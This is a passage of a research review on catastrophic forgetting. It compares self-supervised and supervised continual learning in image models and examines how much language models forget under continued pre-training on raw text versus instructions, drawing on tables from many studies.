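The self-supervised models forgot less and finished with higher accuracy, so their low forgetting can't be explained by a failure to learn. They did learn each task slightly less well. Judging from the CIFAR-100 figures, the supervised features peaked at about 91% accuracy on a task, and SimSiam's at about 85%. When the networks trained on all the tasks together, supervised training reached 93.89% and SimSiam 86.31%. Labels therefore improved final accuracy only when all the data were available at once.

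Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?*, worked with larger images and trained more than 500 models. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs into four parts, in three different ways, and trained networks on the parts in turn, either with labels or with MoCo. They used linear classifiers on 12 other datasets to compare each network with one trained on all four parts together. They also measured how nearest-neighbour accuracy on earlier parts changed as training went on.

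| Division of ImageNet | Shortfall against joint training: labels | Shortfall: MoCo | Change on earlier parts: labels | Change: MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs at random | 4.83 | 1.04 | −9.45 | +3.61 |
| Classes at random | 10.68 | 1.13 | −20.63 | −5.17 |
| Dissimilar groups of classes | 15.75 | 4.62 | −40.43 | −13.24 |

MoCo did better in every row, but it still lost 13 points on earlier parts when successive parts contained very different things. Saving 10% of the old photographs for later training and penalizing changes to important weights together cut its shortfall in that case from 4.62 to 2.10 points.

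Both groups looked for an explanation in the loss landscape, the loss pictured as a surface over all possible settings of the weights. Training moves the network downhill. If it ends in a wide, flat valley, later training can shift the weights some distance with little effect on the old task. Hu and colleagues searched for the most damaging shift within a tenth of the weights' overall size. With photographs divided at random, the worst shift they found removed 47% of the supervised network's accuracy and 14% of MoCo's. They hypothesize that self-supervised models forget less because they end in flatter valleys.

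Their numbers fit the hypothesis only partly. For the dissimilar groups, the damage was 19% with labels and 12% with MoCo, so the two networks were closest in flatness where they differed most in forgetting. Madaan and colleagues compared plots of the landscape by eye. After the first task, the surfaces looked alike for all methods, and only after the twentieth was the surface for the first task smoother in the self-supervised models. They attribute the rougher supervised surface to forgetting. If so, the roughness is a result of forgetting and can't explain it. *Lifelong Representations*, a recent survey by Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues (2026), nevertheless lists flatness as one of the two main explanations, along with the idea that self-supervised features depend less on any particular task.

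### A less consistent advantage

*Self-Supervised Models are Continual Learners* (Fini, Turrisi da Costa and colleagues, 2022) compared six self-supervised methods with supervised training, using linear classifiers. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, forgetting was 6.8 points for the supervised network and at most 1.0 for each of the six self-supervised networks. The results were different on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 130,000 photographs.

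| ImageNet-100, five tasks of 20 classes | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 63.1 | 5.6 |
| BYOL | 66.0 | 2.9 |
| SwAV | 64.4 | 4.3 |
| VICReg | 61.3 | 7.9 |
| SimCLR | 61.5 | 8.1 |
| MoCo, updated version | 62.0 | 8.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 63.1 | 10.7 |

Four of the six self-supervised methods forgot more than supervised training. Barlow Twins forgot almost nothing on CIFAR-100 but more than any other method on ImageNet-100, so a single dataset is a poor basis for a general claim. Fini and colleagues reduced its forgetting to 1.3 points by adding a loss for predicting the old features from the new ones.

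Fini's group also divided ImageNet-100 at random, as Hu's group had done with the full ImageNet. The supervised network finished at 75.9%, ahead of all six self-supervised networks, which scored between 68.9% and 74.0%. MoCo ended 8.7 points below its score with joint training, and the supervised network ended 6.0 points below its own. Hu's group had found the reverse, with MoCo only about one point below joint training. The amount of data may be one reason, since ImageNet-100 is a small fraction of ImageNet and Masip and colleagues note that small datasets for each task can make self-supervised training unstable. Hu's group also measured accuracy on other datasets, while Fini's measured it on the data used in training.

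Another of Fini's comparisons raises the question of how much the models were learning. SimCLR scored 61.5% after training on the five groups of classes in turn, while a SimCLR network trained for the same time on a single group scored 63.1% on the same test. Training on four more groups therefore helped no more than training longer on one.

### Damage to the features and damage to the output

Nearest-neighbour and linear tests examine features, whereas much of the earlier research on supervised forgetting measured accuracy with the old output layer. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues tested the same networks both ways. They trained an 18-layer ResNet with labels on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks. After the last task, its accuracy on the first had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new linear classifier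 trained on the final features reached 64.8%. As with BERT in Tao's experiments, the features retained much more about the first task than the old output layer's accuracy indicated.

The contrast was sharper with two tasks from CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64% with the old output layer, but only from 85.8% to 80.1% with a new linear classifier. In an earlier study of the same set-up, the similarity score CKA for the network's last block was 0.22. By that measure the features had changed greatly, though they were still nearly as useful for the first task.

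Davari and colleagues also trained networks with SimCLR and with SupCon, a supervised relative of SimCLR that uses labels to give pictures of the same class similar representations. SimCLR's linear accuracy on the first task started lower than that of the supervised networks, dropped when training on the second task began, and then stayed almost level. SupCon's accuracy also dropped at first, but then gradually rose. So a method that uses labels had the stability credited to self-supervision, and it was also more accurate.

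A loss of a few points in the features can still matter. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, cite earlier work showing that such "mild" losses reduce what a network accumulates over a long sequence. Their own experiments separate forgetting from another drawback of training in sequence. They divided CIFAR-100 at random into four parts and trained a supervised network on each in turn. With a linear classifier, it reached 64.64% accuracy, against 74.29% for a network that kept access to the earlier parts. They then saved a copy of the first network after every part and gave the classifier the features of all four copies, so that nothing learned at any stage could be lost, which raised accuracy to 70.39%.

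By this estimate, forgetting accounts for a little under six of the missing ten points. The rest comes from the model never seeing the parts together, which makes it harder to find features that suit all of them. Hess and colleagues also found a gap of this kind with Barlow Twins and with I-JEPA, which learns by predicting the features of hidden patches. The shortfall against joint training, one of the two measures in Hu's study, therefore overstates forgetting for either kind of training.

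### The projector

An 18-layer ResNet summarizes each picture in 512 numbers, the features that researchers later test. In ordinary supervised training, these features go straight to the classification head. SimCLR, Barlow Twins and similar methods instead send them through a few more layers, called a projector, and compute the loss on the output. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep the features. The early comparisons therefore changed two things at once, removing the labels and adding a projector.

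Marczak, Cygert and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Supervision for Continual Representation Learning*, separated the two. They added a projector between a supervised network and its classification layer, trained them all on a sequence of tasks, and removed the projector before testing, so the tested network was the same size as one trained without a projector. The table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy after the last task. These scores are lower than Madaan's because the classifier had to choose among all the classes in the dataset, not only those in one task.

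| Final accuracy (%) | Labels, no projector | Labels and projector | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 59.8 | 65.9 | 76.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 tasks | 45.3 | 61.9 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 23.1 | 47.1 | 40.0 |
| ImageNet-100, 5 tasks | 40.4 | 62.4 | 57.0 |

The supervised network came last on every dataset without a projector, but adding one let it beat Barlow Twins on three of the four. On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, the projector added 16.6 points, almost twice the original gap between supervised training and Barlow Twins.

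The exception is CIFAR-10, where Barlow Twins led by more than ten points and no supervised method that Marczak's group tried matched it. Each task had only two classes, so supervised training only required the network to learn one distinction at a time, such as cat versus truck. Learning so little may not produce features that help with the other eight classes.

The projector probably helps because layers close to the loss specialize in the training task. A classifier needs only the information that identifies a picture's class and can discard the rest. Marczak and colleagues found that without a projector, supervised features varied in only about as many independent directions as there were classes. A projector can take over this specialization and leave more varied features in the layers below it. In their measurements, the supervised network's features were more varied with a projector,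 and the variety increased with each new task. On eight other datasets, including pictures of food and birds, average accuracy was 23.3% for plain supervised training, 36.1% for Barlow Twins and 41.9% for supervised training with a projector.

A small projector was enough. A purely linear one gave about 47% on CIFAR-100, close to the result with no projector, while a single block with a linear layer, a normalization step and a simple nonlinearity gave 61.46%. More or wider blocks made little difference. The normalization, which puts each feature on a common scale across a batch of pictures, mattered most. Without it, the same block reached only 53.87%. The choice of loss mattered less than the projector. SupCon scored 23.7% on CIFAR-100 with no projector and 58.1% with the best one.

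The best-controlled comparison in this study is between supervised networks with and without a projector, because they used the same labels and images. The comparison with Barlow Twins is less controlled. The self-supervised networks trained for 500 passes over each task and the supervised ones for 100, although the self-supervised networks used larger batches and so made only about 25% more weight updates. The two kinds of training also distorted the images differently. The study tested the projector's effect only with supervised losses, so it does not show how much of Barlow Twins' resistance to forgetting comes from its projector.

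The original disadvantage of labels also depended on the test. With a linear classifier, Fini's group found almost no difference between plain supervised training and Barlow Twins: 54.1% and 54.3% on CIFAR-100 in five tasks, and 63.1% for both on ImageNet-100. In Marczak's nearest-neighbour tests on the same task splits, the supervised network was about 9 and 17 points behind. The choice of classifier is a likely reason, though the training details may also differ. A linear classifier can give more weight to a useful feature that varies little, while a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the features without reweighting them.

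### Old knowledge or general features?

A network can do well on an old task without remembering anything about it, if its later training produces features that happen to suit the old task. To check for this, Marczak and colleagues used a measure called the task exclusion difference. For a network that trains on task $A$ and then on task $B$,

$$\text{EXC} = \text{accuracy on } A \text{ after } A \to B \;-\; \text{accuracy on } A \text{ after } B \text{ alone}.$$

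A positive value means the earlier training on $A$ still helps. In the table, $A$ is CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and $B$ is either CIFAR-100 or SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Labels, no projector | Labels and projector | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| After CIFAR-10 alone | 93.7 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| After CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100 | 81.3 | 88.8 | 79.1 |
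| After CIFAR-100 alone | 79.4 | 84.5 | 80.8 |
| After CIFAR-10, then SVHN | 29.6 | 62.7 | 54.9 |
| After SVHN alone | 27.3 | 56.3 | 58.6 |

By the usual definition of forgetting, the plain supervised network lost 12.4 points when training moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins lost 9.7, and the supervised network with a projector lost 4.5. The order was the same with SVHN, where they lost 64.1, 33.8 and 30.6 points.

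The task exclusion difference shows no benefit to Barlow Twins from its earlier training on CIFAR-10. After training on CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, it scored 79.1% on CIFAR-10, but a Barlow Twins network that had never trained on CIFAR-10 scored 80.8%. The score therefore came from features that the network would have learned from the second dataset anyway. When the second dataset was SVHN, the earlier training again seemed to do slight harm, though that result varied more between runs. Plain supervised training kept an advantage of about two points from training on CIFAR-10. Supervised training with a projector kept an advantage of 4.3 points after CIFAR-100 and 6.4 after SVHN.

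Low forgetting can therefore mean that a model has retained specific knowledge, or only that its features are broadly useful. Such features are valuable in a general-purpose image model either way, but for retaining specific knowledge, Barlow Twins' results in this experiment are no better than starting again. The same check would be informative for language models, which could keep a general skill such as parsing a sentence, or relearn it from the new text, while losing particular facts.

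### How far the projector result carries over to text

For image models, part of the reported advantage of self-supervised training came from architecture, and models trained with labels could also forget little once the architecture changed. The same explanation may not hold for language models, because a GPT-style model has no projector to discard after training. Its output layer turns the final features directly into word probabilities during training on both raw text and instructions, and the finished model still needs that layer. If such a model forgets less when trained on raw text than on instructions, a projector can't be the reason.

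The damage from labels may not carry over to language models either. An image classifier that only has to separate a handful of classes can discard most of the information in a picture. A chatbot in instruction tuning has to predict each word of an answer from its entire vocabulary, so it can discard much less. BERT with a new classification head is more like the supervised image networks, so a projector might be worth trying there.

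The self-supervised objectives also differ. Next-word prediction has no equivalent of the two distorted copies of a picture that the image methods use. Masip and colleagues warn that researchers do not yet know which findings hold across families of self-supervised methods, and they add that most of the experiments use small networks and small image datasets.

Like Cossu's, these comparisons don't measure how much a self-supervised model forgets when its later training uses labels, because each of their networks used one kind of training from its first task to its last.

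## How much do language models forget when trained further on raw text?

Language models can forget a great deal when developers train them further on raw text, even though this training is self-supervised. In published experiments, scores fell by anywhere from a point or two, on tasks for which the model was retrained, to nearly half, on a test of facts. Chatbots can also lose habits they learned from instruction tuning while their scores on knowledge tests hardly change. Most of these experiments have no comparison group trained on labels or instructions, so they don't show whether that training would have caused more forgetting.

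### Features for later tasks

In *Lifelong Pretraining*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model still remembers the first batch of new text after training on the last, which Cossu and colleagues did not test. Jin's team trained RoBERTa by masked-word prediction on research papers from biomedicine, computer science, materials science and physics, in that order. The training took 20,000 steps, or at most about 5 billion tokens, and made less than one full pass over each field. To test the model on a field, they fine-tuned a copy of it on labelled tasks from that field.

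| Biomedical test | Original RoBERTa | After biomedicine | After all four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins (F1) | 82.03 | 83.74 | 82.09 |
| Role of a sentence in a medical abstract (F1) | 78.07 | 81.10 | 79.60 |
| Log perplexity on biomedical text (lower is better) | 1.993 | 1.210 | 1.654 |

Both task scores fell by about a point and a half, similar to the small losses in Cossu's experiments. But training on the next three fields erased nearly all of what the model had gained from the biomedical papers on the chemistry task, and half of the gain on the other task. The model retained computer science better. The final model scored slightly higher on the two computer science tasks than a model trained on computer science papers alone, though scores on one of them varied by about three points between runs.

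If training on a body of text raised a model's score by only two or three points, a drop of one or two points after fine-tuning can therefore mean that the model has forgotten most of what the text taught it.

### Facts

*Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) tested recall of facts directly, with no retraining before the test. The main model was a T5 with 737 million parameters, which reads a text with gaps and writes the missing pieces. Its pre-training was continued with four passes through 221,779 recent news articles, about 168 million tokens. The test has 17,474 fill-in sentences about facts that no later news should change, such as "The native language of Lee Chang-dong is ___". The share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.17% before the news training to 12.89% after it.

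The model did learn from the news. On facts that had changed since its original training, such as who is prime minister, its score rose from 1.62% to 10.17%. Jang and colleagues summarize the exchange as a ratio:

$$\text{FUAR} = \frac{\text{points lost on unchanging facts}}{\text{points gained on changed facts} + \text{points gained on new facts}}$$

With plain continual pre-training, the model lost slightly more than it gained, at a ratio of 1.08. This is only a rough comparison because the tests differ in difficulty. Answers average 1.3 tokens for unchanging facts and 9.4 for changed facts.

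Repeating the same articles made forgetting worse. When Jang and colleagues trained a model with eight passes over a tenth of the articles, its score on unchanging facts fell to 11.86%, after a fifth as many training steps. With half of that smaller set, again in eight passes, the score fell to 9.68%. In one example from training on the full set, the model still gave Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire after the first and second passes, but switched to Constantinople after the third.

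Perplexity on old text can miss this kind of forgetting. Suppose one token in a hundred is a rare name, and the model's probability for it falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This adds only $\ln(10)/100 \approx 0.023$ to the average loss. If the loss on each of the other 99 tokens falls by 0.03, perplexity goes down even though the model has largely forgotten the names.

Liao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training*, found a pattern like this in GPT-2. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens from the Pile, a general text collection, and then on about 49 billion from SlimPajama, another collection with similar sources. Perplexity on Pile text kept falling during the second stage, with hardly a bump at the switch. Liao and colleagues then picked out names that are more common in the Pile than in SlimPajama and measured two things:

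- whether the model produces the name within 32 tokens when it gets the 32 tokens that came before the name;
- how many of the next 32 tokens it gets right when it gets a passage ending in the name.

Both scores dropped clearly at the switch and recovered only slowly. In a separate run, further training on the test passages lowered perplexity on them by 9%, from 26.03 to 23.74, and nearly tripled the first score, from 0.53% to 1.45%. The measure based on names is evidently much more sensitive than perplexity. Liao and colleagues' experiment shows that forgetting can go undetected when measured by perplexity, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many facts a current model would lose. The scores are tiny because a small GPT-2 rarely recalls a name at all, and the names were chosen to be ones that the second collection seldom mentions.

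The best evidence for current models comes from Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, and on average it is much more reassuring. They trained six open base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of educational web pages, collected after each model's original data ended. Every model's average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original. Five of the six models improved on questions about news from before the cutoff, by a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight.

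Öncel and colleagues also counted the individual answers that changed. The table shows these changes for questions about events before the cutoff, as a percentage of all questions of each type.

| Model | True/false: newly right | True/false: newly wrong | Multiple choice: newly right | Multiple choice: newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
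| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

Only the two OLMo2 models improved in plain accuracy on both kinds of question. In all six models, 8% to 13% of true/false answers went from right to wrong. Some of those changes are noise, since a model that guessed at random both times would go from right to wrong on a quarter of the questions. We can't tell how much of the change is real forgetting without knowing how many answers differ between two equivalent training runs.

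The choice of text partly explains the good averages. Between 60% and 70% of the web addresses in the new data had appeared in earlier crawls, so some of the training repeated pages from before the cutoff. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement on older facts mainly to this overlap. They argue that the overlap is realistic, since a developer updating a model on fresh web data would see it too. The result is weaker evidence of what happens when a company trains a model on its own manuals or on a new language.

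### Learning from examples in the prompt

Users of base models depend on in-context learning, in which a model can often learn a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) measured how this ability changes when an English-centred model is trained on another language. They used about 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens each of Basque, Arabic and Indonesian.

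Their test, Copain, needs almost no language. A prompt might give the examples "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by "19, 81, 88:". The model has to work out that it should name the largest number. In other versions, the answer is the smallest or middle number, the odd one out, or the letter that comes first in the alphabet. The last column of the table gives the result when English made up 20% of the training text.

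| Model and new language | Perplexity in the new language | Copain accuracy (%) | Copain after training with some English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 23.64 → 3.58 | 44.67 → 20.12 | 43.43 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 13.66 → 2.79 | 49.23 → 29.43 | 47.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 2.28 → 1.48 | 51.90 → 43.59 | 50.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.18 → 1.82 | 41.32 → 41.19 | 42.04 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 4.36 → 2.12 | 44.67 → 23.80 | 32.60 |
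| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 6.27 → 3.05 | 44.67 → 27.34 | 30.79 |

In-context learning collapsed in Llama 2 while perplexity looked good, but this was perplexity on the new language, which the training was optimizing. The drop in in-context learning is worse than the raw scores suggest, because a program that copied a random item from each list would score about 31%. After training on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B scored 20%, so in many cases it probably didn't answer with an item from the list at all.

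This loss kept the model from using what it had learned. On multiple-choice tests in Basque, with solved examples in the prompt, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose only from 27.43% to 28.89% after training on Basque alone. With some English in the training data, it reached 34.14%. The two versions predicted Basque text about equally well, so perplexity alone would not have shown the difference.

Most of the damage came very early. In the Basque experiment, Llama 2 7B's Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, then partly recovered. The model's weights moved further in the first ten steps than they did over an entire training run that included English. Elhady and colleagues think the sudden change of language causes this jump, and that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 declined less because they already predicted Basque fairly well. The Basque results fit this explanation, but the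 newer models differ from Llama 2 in many other ways.

*Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (2026) shows that perplexity can still mislead with recent models. Loss on Tajik text fell in every run, but accuracy on a reading test improved only when both the model and the training corpus were large enough. The other runs failed to gain reading skill but did not necessarily lose any.

### Chat behaviour

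Training a chatbot on ordinary documents gives it no practice at responding to users. Li and Lee (2024), in *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 1 billion tokens of general text in Traditional Chinese. The model had already been through instruction tuning and training on human preferences. Comparing the retrained model with the base model, which had neither, shows how much the Chinese text undid the effects of that earlier training.

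| Test (%) | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in English (MMLU) | 46.5 | 46.6 | 49.1 |
| Everyday reasoning in English (HellaSwag) | 78.6 | 78.6 | 77.6 |
| Exam questions in Chinese | 32.2 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| Truthfulness, English | 39.0 | 44.6 | 40.2 |
| Toxic output, English prompts | 20.30 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Toxic output, Chinese prompts | 24.80 | 0.22 | 5.74 |
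| Repeated four-token sequences, English prompts | 84.3 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| Repeated four-token sequences, Chinese prompts | 79.6 | 10.3 | 55.2 |
| Chinese prompts answered in Chinese | 79.45 | 0.95 | 83.50 |

Further training on raw text barely changed the model's knowledge. The model mostly lost what had distinguished it from the base model, including 4.4 of the 5.6 points of truthfulness that chat training had added. It also began to repeat itself badly in Chinese. When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the original chat model wrote a long, orderly answer in English. The retrained model answered in Chinese but soon kept repeating that the city had a long history and rich cultural resources.

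Not every change in the table is a loss. Most people who ask a question in Chinese want an answer in Chinese, and this was presumably one reason for the training. The toxicity figures are also still well below the base model's, so training on Chinese text undid only part of the safety training. But toxic output in Chinese rose from about one response in 450 to about one in 17.

The knowledge tests would have missed all of this. Li and Lee scored them by checking which of the listed answers had the highest probability under the model, so the model never had to write a sensible reply. They also didn't run a dedicated test of instruction following. According to *IKnow* (2025), instruction-tuned models can lose this ability after continual pre-training. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found weaker adherence to formats and constraints in specialized models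 such as Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math.

Newer chat models still forget. *Made in Hungary* (2026) compared three Hungarian adaptations with the models they started from, which included Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Performance fell on every benchmark, except that the adapted Llama 3.1 did about as well as the original on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The size of the loss varied with the model and the task.

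### Why BERT-style models seemed safer

Much of the contrast with the 2022 results arises because those studies usually fine-tuned the model before testing it. Cossu's group did this in most of their tests, and Jin and colleagues did it for all their task scores, but people use chatbots without this extra step.

Jang and colleagues show how much this matters by testing the same T5 model both ways. After training it on news, they fine-tuned it on tasks that draw on Wikipedia, which was part of its original training data.

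| Test | Labelled examples for fine-tuning | Before the news (%) | After the news (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging facts | None | 24.17 | 12.89 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 2,284,168 | 44.64 | 44.08 |
| Missing facts, of kinds absent from the fine-tuning (zsRE) | 147,909 | 4.40 | 2.04 |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 87,372 | 25.63 | 24.93 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 88,869 | 17.64 | 14.36 |
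| Checking claims (FEVER) | 104,966 | 80.39 | 78.02 |

The first two tests draw their facts from the same collection. Without fine-tuning, the model lost nearly half its score. After fine-tuning on more than two million examples, it lost about half a point. The third row is the most informative because its test covers kinds of facts that the fine-tuning did not, and the score again fell by half. Jang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning let the models regain the old knowledge, and that some test answers also appeared in the fine-tuning data. Either way, a good score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the knowledge was available beforehand.

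Even a little fine-tuning may help. Jang's group also trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on a tenth of the news articles. Before testing it on unchanging facts, they fine-tuned it with a single pass over 5,000 similar examples. It scored 35.88%, only 2.2 points lower than before training on the news. T5, trained on the same articles at the same learning rate but tested without this fine-tuning, lost 6.7 points. The two models also differ in design, which may explain part of the gap.

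The type of text also matters. Cossu's models were trained further on English physics abstracts and Li and Lee's on Chinese, a much bigger change for a model trained mostly on English. But T5 lost nearly half its score after training on English news, so a large loss doesn't require a new language. A chat model also has more to forget than BERT. Its conversational behavior comes from a comparatively short final stage of training, and raw text contains little that would reinforce it.

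If the lack of retraining is the problem, developers can train the base model on the raw text first and do the instruction tuning afterwards. Öncel and colleagues tried this with OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both models kept the gains from the new web text after instruction tuning. Not everyone can repeat the instruction tuning, however, because the makers of open models often publish a chat model without its instruction-tuning data.

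A cheaper route is to train the base model on raw text and then add the change in its weights to the existing chat model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (\theta_{\text{base, after}} - \theta_{\text{base, before}})$$

The chat model never trains on the raw text. The method can work because a base model and its chat version usually have very similar weights, so a change that works in one has a good chance of working in the other. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), a study of Portuguese reports on oil drilling, uses a version of this method because training directly on raw text may make a chat model worse at following instructions.

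Good benchmark scores after continual pre-training are not enough to show that a model still behaves like a chatbot. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of language models for clinical use, the final models showed no catastrophic forgetting on German tests of general knowledge, science, arithmetic and everyday reasoning, and in several cases they scored slightly higher than the models they started from. But Llama-2-7b-chat also kept its scores on similar tests while becoming less truthful and starting to repeat itself.

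## Do language models forget less from raw text than from questions and instructions?

The closest comparisons in language models show no consistent advantage for raw text. In one, a chat model trained on raw news articles lost more reasoning ability than a copy that learned the same news from instructions. In a much smaller experiment, raw text seemed to preserve existing facts better than questions and answers did. The largest study found nearly the same amount of forgetting after further pre-training on code as after instruction tuning. All these models learn by predicting the next token, whatever the format, so the comparisons are more informative about the form of the training text than about the loss function.

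### The same news as articles and as instructions

In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to teach a model the contents of a small collection of documents. They started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and a set of English news articles. For the raw-text version, they trained the model on the articles themselves.

For the instruction version, GPT-4o-mini listed the people, companies and other entities in each article and extracted facts about each one. It then removed duplicates and wrote several paraphrases of every fact. A template turned each paraphrase into the answer to a request such as "Tell me a fact about [entity name]."

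Training on raw articles left the chat model poor at conversation and at following instructions, so Ovadia and colleagues then tuned it on 10,000 general instructions from OpenOrca, a public collection. The instruction version didn't need this extra step because they had mixed general instructions with the news facts from the start. As a control, they also tuned a copy of the original model on OpenOrca alone.

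| Score (%) | Original chat model | General instructions only | Raw articles, then general instructions | Rephrased articles, then general instructions | News facts as instructions, mixed with general ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the news | 22.4 | – | 45.0 | 41.2 | 56.5 |
| Average of nine general benchmarks | 61.0 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.6 | 22.1 | 35.3 |
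| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 75.6 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 75.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 68.2 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70.1 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 67.1 | 67.0 |

The raw-text model ended 3.5 points below the instruction model on the general benchmarks. It had also learned less of the news, so the instruction model did not retain more by learning less. The instruction model also learned far more from a separate set of documents about 23 invented companies, answering 81.8% of questions correctly, compared with 4.2% for the raw-text model.

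Nearly three-quarters of the gap on the general benchmarks comes from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. Both usually require a model to write out its working before answering, so the raw-text model may have lost that habit more than any knowledge. On trivia, it scored one point higher than the instruction model, and on MMLU the two were level. Raw text also made the model worse at using a document in its prompt. When the prompt included the relevant articles, the original model answered 70.7% of the news questions correctly, the raw-text model 66.1% and the instruction model 80.0%.

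The two versions shared a starting model and a set of articles, but they differed in several other ways:

- The instruction model saw each fact in several wordings, while the raw-text model saw the articles as published.
- GPT-4o-mini wrote the facts, and journalists wrote the articles.
- One model received general instructions throughout, and the other only at the end, at a tenth of the learning rate.

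The fourth column of scores bears on the first two differences. For that version, Ovadia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each article 100 times in prose, and trained the model on the results. Its average on the general benchmarks was almost the same as with the original articles, so neither repetition in different wordings nor machine-written text was enough to protect it from forgetting.

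The timing of the general instructions is harder to rule out. Ovadia and colleagues suspect that mixing them in limited forgetting, and another of their baselines fits this idea. They trained another copy of the model on synthetic documents about pairs of entities, with general data mixed in, and then tuned it on instructions. It scored 29.8% on MMLU-Pro, less than four points below the original, while the raw-text model dropped 11. In the control, general instructions alone raised the average to 63.6%, so the format of the news facts may have contributed little to the instruction model's 63.9%. Ovadia and colleagues did not test this by mixing the same general instructions into the raw articles. They also ran the forgetting tests on only one model and one set of articles.

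### Forty passages and 21 questions

*Autolearn* (Choi, 2026) reports a result in the other direction. In the Autolearn procedure, a model picks out passages it predicts poorly, writes questions and answers about them, checks its own answers and trains on the pairs that pass. Choi compares this with next-word training on the plain passages, with no prompts or answers. Most researchers would call that continual pre-training, but Choi labels it "SFT", the usual abbreviation for supervised fine-tuning, so a reader who takes the label at face value would get the comparison backwards.

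The main experiment trained Qwen3-14B on 40 short science passages, half reporting recent discoveries and half containing plausible falsehoods. The raw-text version trained on the passages alone. In a typical run, the other version trained on the same passages plus 211 question-answer pairs and 21 notes about claims the model could not confirm. In both versions, training changed only small sets of weights added to the last eight of the model's 40 layers.

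After three passes, Choi asked each model 21 questions about the discoveries, 50 times each, and counted how often the right answer appeared.

| Correct answers (%) | Before training | Raw passages | Questions and answers, plus passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keratin and teeth | 100 | 90 | 68 |
| El Capitan supercomputer | 92 | 100 | 78 |
| Shingles vaccine study in Wales | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Surface area of a porous material | 52 | 92 | 84 |
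| Number of neurons in the heart | 74 | 94 | 100 |
| Gene linked to severe morning sickness | 28 | 16 | 80 |
| Material beneath a graphene semiconductor | 6 | 28 | 54 |
| Average of all 21 questions | 26.9 | 29.3 | 31.1 |

Choi concludes that training on raw text better preserves what the model already knew, while training on questions and answers better teaches new facts. The table shows that pattern, but it is weak evidence about forgetting because every question concerns a passage the models had just trained on. The raw-text model still knew about El Capitan, for example, but it had read about El Capitan three more times, so its score reflects both what it remembered and what it had just read. A test of forgetting would use questions about something absent from the new text. The closest this study comes is a set of questions on topics adjacent to the false passages. Accuracy on those stayed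 at 90% for every version, which shows no forgetting from either format.

Question-answer training's advantage in teaching new facts comes from two items, the gene and the graphene material. On the other 19 questions, the average was 30.1% after raw-text training and 27.4% after question-answer training, compared with 27.9% before any training. The question-answer version had about 270 training examples in each pass, against 40 for raw text, so the two versions did not train for the same amount of time.

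Asking a question 50 times measures how likely one trained model is to answer correctly, but not how much the result would change if the model were trained again. Choi trained a second question-answer model with a small change to the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, and found no overall effect. Yet the second model named the gene correctly 60% of the time, compared with 80% for the first. Gaps of 20 points on a single question are therefore not worth interpreting.

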